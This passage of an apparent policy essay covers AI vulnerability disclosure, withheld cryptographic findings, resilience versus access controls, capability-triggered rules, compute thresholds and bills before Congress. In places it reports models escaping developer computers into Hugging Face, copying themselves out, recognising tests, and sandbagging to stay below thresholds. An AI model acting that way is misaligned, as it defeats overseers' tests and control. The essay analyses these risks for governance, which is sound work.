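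The count of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws with a published fix out of 5,087 reported. The figure of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Neither 217 nor 629 includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain VulnCheck's sharp tone.

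Even by the higher count, maintainers fixed only 629 flaws in the nearly seven months from Glasswing's launch to 2 November, or about 92 a month. At that rate, a five-month delay would allow roughly 460 fixes, or 9% of the flaws reported, and the rest would take another four years. To fix them all in five months, maintainers would have had to work about eleven times faster. Extending the delay by a month would have added about 92 fixes, while doubling the speed for the original five months would have added about 460. This calculation treats all flaws as equally important and ignores that Anthropic reported many of them late in the period, but it still suggests that paying maintainers might do more good than extending the delay.

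The main constraint is human attention. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by scanning open-source projects, but that people had reviewed only about 6,000. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws.

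Companies with their own security staff seem to have used the time better. Epoch AI cites a report by Palo Alto Networks, one of the Glasswing partners, that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The claim is the company's own account, and it covers OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

In August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Intelligence agencies gave a similar warning in June, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported.

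Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This may mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that defenders fixed the important flaws first.

The time available for fixing each flaw is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January the company will normally wait 30 days, instead of 90, before publishing a serious flaw. Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The ledger supports this, since findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks. Anthropic will allow more time for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

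### Withholding the cryptographic discoveries

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

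Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people already rely on.

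Here defenders know to use the delay to move to the post-quantum standards. These newer algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Eight large technology companies backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had thought this was an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes because the transition was already under way.

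The delay may still be too short. If others took five months from the announcement to find the same weaknesses, they would do so in early May 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI might not have finished by then. Hospitals and small government offices will probably take longer. Changing algorithms also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

Withholding the methods makes sense whether or not superintelligence is achievable, because the cryptographic weaknesses threaten banking and private messages either way. The main drawback is that outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Governments could reduce this problem by letting independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence.

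### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of taking "extraordinary" measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by asking:

- whether it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but have not yet seen, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists
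- whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse
- whether it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every control. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention. But they doubt that export controls can keep dangerous abilities from the public, because people anywhere can download an open-weight model or use a closed one over the internet.

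Their practical objection is that AI lacks a good chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The basic techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals catch up within months. A country that relied mainly on access controls could be vulnerable if someone found a much cheaper way to train models, particularly if it had neglected its other defences.

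Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the controls to escalate. A government serious about stopping the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of controls where they would stop. They fear a permanent expansion of the state's power over what people may build and publish, because future technologies will also be open to misuse.

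Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the American government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so they limited exports, proposed guaranteeing the government a way to read private communications, and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an opposing precedent, since Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

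They argue that defenders have coped with powerful hacking tools before. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, building safer browsers and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict computers. For years, free programs have also found certain kinds of flaw on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

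Kapoor and Narayanan want the same kind of effort now for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker has used AI.

### How far society can adapt

The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who praises the normal technology view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but asks what happens if it is wrong. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because new dangers can emerge that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

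Epoch AI's findings give Thompson some support. The free programs that Kapoor and Narayanan describe find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting them. Defenders who coped with tools that find flaws may not cope as well with tools that exploit them, because attackers can now strike sooner after learning of a flaw. The encryption precedent is also imperfect, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a tool that writes exploits can help either attackers or defenders.

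The normal technology view also creates a problem for resilience. If hospitals take years to adopt useful AI, they will probably take years to adopt better defences too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't face the same delay, since a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a large institution. Fixes under Glasswing have been slow, which suggests that slow defence is a serious problem even for software that experts are trying to repair.

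Resilience also burdens bystanders. Kapoor and Narayanan object to burdening AI companies for harm that criminals cause, but Stenberg had to sort through the reports even though he did not cause the harm either. Governments could charge AI companies for some of this work, but that would bring back part of the burden Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid.

Jackson points to another limit. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures combine in unforeseen ways and leave little time to respond. AI agents act quickly and will often work inside such systems. Jackson concludes that we should invest in recovery because prevention will sometimes fail, but recovery is possible only if the damage is limited.

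Someone who believes superintelligence is achievable can argue that resilience may not protect people from it. People can strengthen the defences they know about, but a system far more capable than the best humans might find a weakness nobody has considered, and nobody could recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control.

However, most access controls would also fail in that case. Checking customers doesn't stop a model from escaping its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Weight security could help if it also stopped a model from copying itself out, but a superintelligent system might defeat that too. Anyone who expects such a system therefore has more reason to question building it at all than to decide who can buy it.

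The encryption restrictions were eventually reversed, which counts against the fear that controls always grow. The June executive order, issued after the essay appeared, requests early access from companies but does not require it, although bills that would make companies get approval before release would go much further. Supporters of a control can answer part of this objection by writing its limits into law. A law could let officials delay a model's release for six months, for instance, but end the delay early if a comparable open-weight model appeared.

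### Which controls both sides can support

DNA order screening is the clearest candidate for a policy that makes sense whether or not superintelligence is achievable. People could try to make a biological weapon without AI, so someone who doubts superintelligence is achievable also has reason to support screening. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as resilience, although it also limits who can obtain something dangerous. Unlike restrictions on AI models, screening applies to a physical product that an attacker may need regardless of the advice they have received.

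Many DNA companies already screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the White House told federal agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from companies that screen, and in May 2025 an executive order called for revising or replacing those rules. When screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a company that doesn't do it.

Screening also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and that some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

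The case for screening depends little on forecasts of superintelligence. To use invented figures, suppose screening costs $50 million a year and would stop one in ten attacks, each of which would do $1 trillion of damage. Screening then pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1 in 2,000. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is achievable can estimate that chance from the history of biological weapons and laboratory accidents.

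Several other controls make sense in a limited form under both forecasts. Ordinary security for model weights protects a company's property as well as the public. Short staged releases do little harm if defenders get the model first and use the time. Customer checks are reasonable for functions such as exploit writing, if small organisations can pass them. Withholding an attack method until people can protect themselves is already normal practice in computer security. The case for chip export controls depends more on the forecast, because a sceptic sees lost sales and perhaps a modest military benefit, while a believer may see extra time before a rival builds superintelligence.

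Of the access controls, lasting limits on open-weight models are the hardest to justify without assuming that superintelligence is achievable. Defenders also use these models to find software flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). An American ban would not bind Z.ai, so it could deprive American researchers of domestic open models while attackers downloaded Chinese ones. An effective ban would need agreement between governments, including China's.

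Suppose such a ban cost $20 billion a year in lost uses and would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes. The concerned experts' initial estimate of a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 equals a little under 0.4% a year, so the ban would be worthwhile if a catastrophe did more than about $54 trillion of damage, roughly half a year of world output. The sceptics' estimate of 0.1% equals about 0.0013% a year, so the damage would have to exceed $15 quadrillion, more than a century of output. Someone who values humanity's survival highly enough might accept the ban even then, but most sceptics would first want to know why governments wouldn't do more good by spending the money on defences.

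## Rules triggered by measured capability

A lasting ban on open-weight models would cost money immediately, regardless of what AI turned out to be able to do. A rule triggered by a measured capability postpones most of that cost until AI has the specified capability or experts expect it soon.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a legislature worries about AI systems that could copy themselves to outside computers and keep running there. To turn that worry into a triggered rule, it has to decide six things.

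| Part of the rule | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Copying itself to outside computers and staying there despite efforts to remove it |
| Test | Ten attempts in a sealed imitation of the internet |
| Threshold | At least one success |
| Required response | The company keeps the model on isolated computers and doesn't release it |
| Who decides | A government agency, using results from an independent laboratory |
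| How the duty ends | The company's controls stop the model in a longer series of attempts |

The number of attempts can change a test's result. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has only about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a ten-attempt test would probably miss the capability. Sixty attempts would catch it about 95% of the time, but would take longer and cost more. The last row, which covers how the duty ends, is easy to neglect. A sceptic will suspect that a duty with no end is really a permanent restriction, and a believer gets little protection from one that the company can end by passing a single easy test.

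Such rules appeal to both sceptics and believers in superintelligence. Sceptics expect that a trigger set at far-superhuman abilities will never be met, so the rule should add little burden beyond the tests, while believers expect it to be met and want the protection when it is. In the earlier loss table, the triggered licence was the best policy for anyone who put the chance of superintelligence between about 0.7% and 66%.

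If a sceptic would reject the required response once the trigger had fired, their agreement to the rule is only a bet that it won't fire. A negotiator can check by asking whether the sceptic would still accept the response if a test showed the ability. Many sceptics could accept isolating a model that copies itself, since such a model would be a serious nuisance even if superintelligence were impossible.

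### From if-then commitments to law

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if its model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about when such abilities will appear can still agree on what should happen if they appear.

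Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Companies soon weakened some of these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha describes a similar provision from Anthropic and points out that it relaxes a commitment without improving anyone's protection. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, because it thought stopping would achieve little while rivals continued.

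Other changes made the frameworks stricter or broader. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company that can rewrite its thresholds may improve them, but it can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it.

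Legislators have made some of these promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which must include the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies still choose the thresholds and can change them, as long as they publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice similarly asks companies to define levels of risk by what their models can do. METR's guide for lab staff covers both sets of rules, as well as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

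### Compute as a stand-in for capability

A regulator can't test every model for every dangerous ability just to find out which ones the law covers. Legislators therefore often start with a compute threshold, a cut-off for the amount of calculation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For most language models, a good approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

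where the parameters are the numbers a model learns and the tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 10^25 operations to train.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Companies know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, so they can tell by then whether a law will apply.

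Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and it gets worse with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a company could match it using an eighth as many. The new model would be just as capable, but California's threshold would not cover it. After about 27 months, an equally capable model could fall below the EU's threshold too.

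Developers can also improve a model in ways that total training compute measures poorly or not at all, such as giving it more time to work on each question. Cheaper chips let more companies cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer unusual. The threshold can therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that legislators be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as change its value. California has started to address this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53.

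Governments could instead regulate by company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for this and suggests covering companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. The rules would then apply to a company's security, research practices and unreleased models. A start-up adapting a free model would be exempt, but so would a small group that stole a powerful model or copied its abilities cheaply.

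The two methods can work together. A company's size could determine whether it has to run tests, and the results could determine what it has to do next. Sceptics should find this easier to accept than a rule that treats every large model as dangerous, because a big company with harmless models would pay only for testing.

### How early the trigger has to fire

A trigger set at the dangerous level itself fires too late if the response takes time. A company may need months to improve its security, and an agency may need longer to hire staff and write orders. If capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger must sit at

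2^(−L/D)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of four months and a response that takes 12, capability doubles three times before the response is ready, so the trigger must sit at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every two months, it must sit at one sixty-fourth.

| Capability doubles every | Trigger if the response takes 12 months | Trigger if it takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
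| 7 months | About 3/10 of the dangerous level | About 2/3 |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 months | 1/64 | 1/4 |

If a government expects faster progress, it has to set the trigger earlier, which costs more. Suppose it expects capability to double every two months and sets the trigger at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, but capability actually doubles every four months. Companies will then be under the duty for 24 months before capability reaches that level, twice as long as the response needs. If the duty costs $100 million a month, the extra 12 months cost $1.2 billion. If progress stops at one-twentieth of the dangerous level, companies will keep paying to prepare for a danger that never arrives. If the government instead expects a four-month doubling time and sets the trigger at one-eighth, but capability doubles every two months, it will have only six months' notice instead of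 the 12 it needs.

A government can make the rule less sensitive to the forecast by preparing its response ahead of time. If the forecast doubling time drops from four months to two, the trigger has to fall to an eighth of its previous level when the response takes 12 months, but only to half when it takes four. Having draft orders, trained inspectors and secure computers ready would shorten the response and let officials set the trigger higher. Sceptics have reason to fund this preparation because it could spare them years of unnecessary duties, and believers because it protects them if progress is faster than expected.

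The best-known measurements of the doubling time come from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and doesn't mean the model works alone for two hours.

METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recently, it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

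The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals about 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of warning at a four-month doubling time. Human completion times are least certain for long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

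The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation for September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, but Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A trigger set at an eight-hour task would already have fired under the extrapolation. On OpenAI's internal measure, the horizon would have to double more than five times to reach eight hours. That would take about 21 months at one doubling every four months, and longer if Naam is right that the internal figure grows more slowly.

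Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has published less of this data and may be ahead. But METR also found a gap between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgement. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. A legislature therefore has to choose the kind of work a trigger measures as carefully as it chooses the threshold.

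### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for the feedback loop that believers in superintelligence worry about most, in which AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. The trigger applies when Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's contribution to research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power.

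In a February report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a no, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The July threshold covers that possibility.

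In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the confidential version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

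Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks' work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on its observations of current models.

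METR's evidence is open to dispute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. A sceptic can reasonably say that this range does not establish a doubling. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. The reviewers who saw the redacted material still thought the case for acceleration was strong, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not see that material, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

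The answer also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who tested only released models could therefore miss an acceleration that the company can see.

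Even a doubling of overall progress would be a late signal of how much research AI is doing. Cotra reasons that a company improves its models partly through better methods and partly through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a simple model, progress in methods is proportional to

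√(research labour × computing power for experiments).

To double or triple the pace of overall progress with the same computing power, a company needs four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses the current figure is about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a trigger that measured researchers' speed would have fired well before one that measured overall progress.

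Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

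Yet at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the remark in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). Both statements could be true if the help grew during the autumn, or if it was large but still less than a doubling. An outsider can't tell which happened. If a law used Anthropic's threshold, the agency in charge would need the same measurements from both companies.

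### Triggers based on expectation

If Anthropic's threshold had covered only observed progress, the company could have said on 10 November that the threshold had not yet been met. Including expected progress gives an earlier warning but makes the duty depend on the forecast that sceptics and believers dispute.

Suppose a law applies to any company that thinks its research will probably be going twice as fast within a year. Two companies each measure a speed-up of 1.6. One is run by people who believe superintelligence is achievable, and it puts the chance of doubling at 70% and has to restrict its research, while the other is run by sceptics, who put the chance at 10% and carry on. The law burdens the company that takes the danger seriously and gives it a reason to lower its forecast. It also removes the main attraction of a triggered rule for sceptics, because the duty can now begin on the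 basis of someone else's prediction.

Rules that depend on a prediction are less controversial when the predicted event is simple. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The company can predict this without a theory of intelligence because it has planned the training run. Predicting that research will accelerate is far harder. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

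Rules based on measured capability still depend on forecasts. A trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level leaves a year to respond if capability doubles every four months, but less if it grows faster. Legislators can set the forecasting method in advance. For example, an agency could measure the doubling time over the previous year and use it, with the known length of the response, to calculate where the trigger should be. People who expect superintelligence may object that this misses a sudden acceleration, and sceptics may object that the trend could flatten, but both can check the calculation without accepting the other's view of where AI is heading.

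Another way to limit the dispute is to match the strength of the duty to the kind of evidence. Expected progress might trigger only more frequent tests, confidential reports and preparation for a response. An agency could delay a model or stop training only after progress had been observed. Believers would get an earlier start, and sceptics would not have to accept heavy restrictions based on a prediction alone. Believers who expect very fast progress may still think the second stage comes too late, in which case the first has to include enough preparation to make the later response quick.

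### Why a trigger might fail to fire

A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because evaluators can miss an ability the model already has. The model may fail because it lacked the right tools, because the testers allowed it too little computation, or because nobody found the instructions that brought out its best work. METR takes at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, partly because its staff have to look for runs where the model cheated and check that its budget was large enough. A stricter rule would require the company to show that a model lacks the ability, but no finite set of tests can prove that, so a rule comes closer to a ban the more it relies on such proof.

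Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. It also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Ordinary measurement errors can raise or lower a score, but sandbagging always lowers it, which can keep a model below the threshold. Sandbagging might also become more common as models become more capable. Testers can compare results with what the model does in real work, or train it directly on the task to see whether its score jumps. Neither check is certain to catch a system far more capable than its testers.

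A company that writes the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result has a conflict of interest. It can reach a convenient answer without lying. For example, Anthropic could honestly describe 1.97 as less than two, although "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outside body should make the decision, and it should have the right to see unreleased models and the power to order further tests.

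Commercial pressure can discourage a company from acting even after a trigger fires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If so, the event that should prompt caution is also the company's commercial goal. A declaration that research is going twice as fast warns regulators but may also encourage investors. Mengesha suggests that companies could put up a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act on their declared trigger. The bond would have to be worth more than the lead a company could gain by carrying on.

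Uncertainty about where the danger begins can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contribute money to a shared fund to avoid a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups cooperated well when they knew how much they had to contribute, even if they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the required amount.

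Companies can have less reason to pay for safety when they don't know how much is needed to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose ten AI companies can each spend $1 billion on safety, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $5 billion. If everyone knows that it takes ten contributions to prevent the catastrophe, and nine companies have paid, the tenth saves $5 billion by spending $1 billion. But if the number needed could be anything from one to 20, with equal probability, each contribution cuts the risk by five percentage points. That is worth only $250 million to the company that pays, so no company pays, even though each contribution would be worth $2.5 billion to the group.

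The finding is partly encouraging for triggered rules. Sceptics and believers disagree mainly about how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, and people in the experiments could cooperate without knowing the severity. With a precise legal threshold, each company would also know exactly when its rivals must act. But companies still wouldn't know where the real danger begins, and unlike players in a laboratory game, they could lobby to change the threshold. An enforceable rule could still change their incentives by penalising companies that don't comply.

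### The proposals before Congress

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would give the government more control over the trigger and the response. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor or status | Representative Lori Trahan, revised bill | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with backers from both parties |
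| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Officials can block a dangerous model | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Officials can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Main weakness | No binding federal safety standards | The approval comes after a company may have used the model internally | Most measures take 18 months to start |

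The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what a sceptic might accept, since most companies would face only evaluation. But it has no binding standards, so a company may not know what result would lead officials to block its model, and the experiments suggest that such vagueness discourages cooperation. The MONITOR Act sets a clear decision point at release. That suits misuse by customers, such as hacking, better than dangers from automated research, which can begin inside the company before release. It also requires approval even if no test has found a dangerous ability, so a sceptic would have to accept a burden from the start.

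The SAFE AI Act addresses the lead-time problem most directly. If officials could hold the doubling time to at least six months, a 12-month response would need a trigger at one-quarter of the dangerous level instead of one-eighth or one sixty-fourth. They would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce this, and the dispute over METR's and Naam's figures suggests that none exists yet. The 18-month delay is a serious problem if progress is fast, because capability would grow about 23-fold in that time if it doubled every four months, and 512-fold if it doubled every two.

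Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

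The waiting period is triggered by capability and aimed at the feedback loop. At a four-month doubling time, 60 to 90 days is half to three-quarters of a doubling, which could give evaluators time to test a model but is much too short for a response that takes a year. If AI contributes little to research, the delay disrupts little, because a company that loses its newest model's help for three months can carry on with its staff and older models. A sceptic may therefore find the rule tolerable. For a believer, the delay becomes more valuable as models do more of the work, but the temptation to define "much stronger" in a way that avoids it also grows.

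The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to slow automated research without naming a threshold for using them. Amodei's plan supplies one possible threshold but would still need such tools, because officials can't enforce a wait if they can't tell which models a company is using for research.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own rules to serve its interests. The suspicion is reasonable. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who all lead competing AI companies, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Large companies can also bear fixed costs that small ones can't. If testing and legal advice cost $20 million, that would be trivial for a company worth $500 billion but would equal 40% of the value of a start-up worth $50 million.

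How justified the charge is depends on what triggers the rule. A rule that applies only to companies with the most capable models would spare start-ups, and a required wait before using the newest model would first affect the companies that proposed it. But each American rival would face the same wait when it reached the same level, so the leaders' ranking might not change, and only developers beyond the reach of American law would gain ground. Sacks would have a stronger case if the leading companies also chose the tests or kept the results secret from competitors. Congress could reduce that risk by giving an independent body control over the threshold, publishing the test methods where safe, and exempting any company whose models fall clearly below the threshold.

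## Reviewing and revising policy as evidence arrives

Congress could pass a sensible AI law in 2027 and find by 2029 that the facts behind it have changed. The danger might be smaller than legislators expected, the law might cost more, or developers might find a way to build dangerous models it doesn't cover.

Compute thresholds already have the last of these problems. Legislators chose them when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which did better largely because they spent longer reasoning about each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if progress no longer depends on pretraining, laws based on it could stop working just as new methods bring new risks. Those laws would stay in force, and sceptics of superintelligence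 would still bear their costs, but believers would no longer get the protection they wanted.

### Four ways to keep a law current

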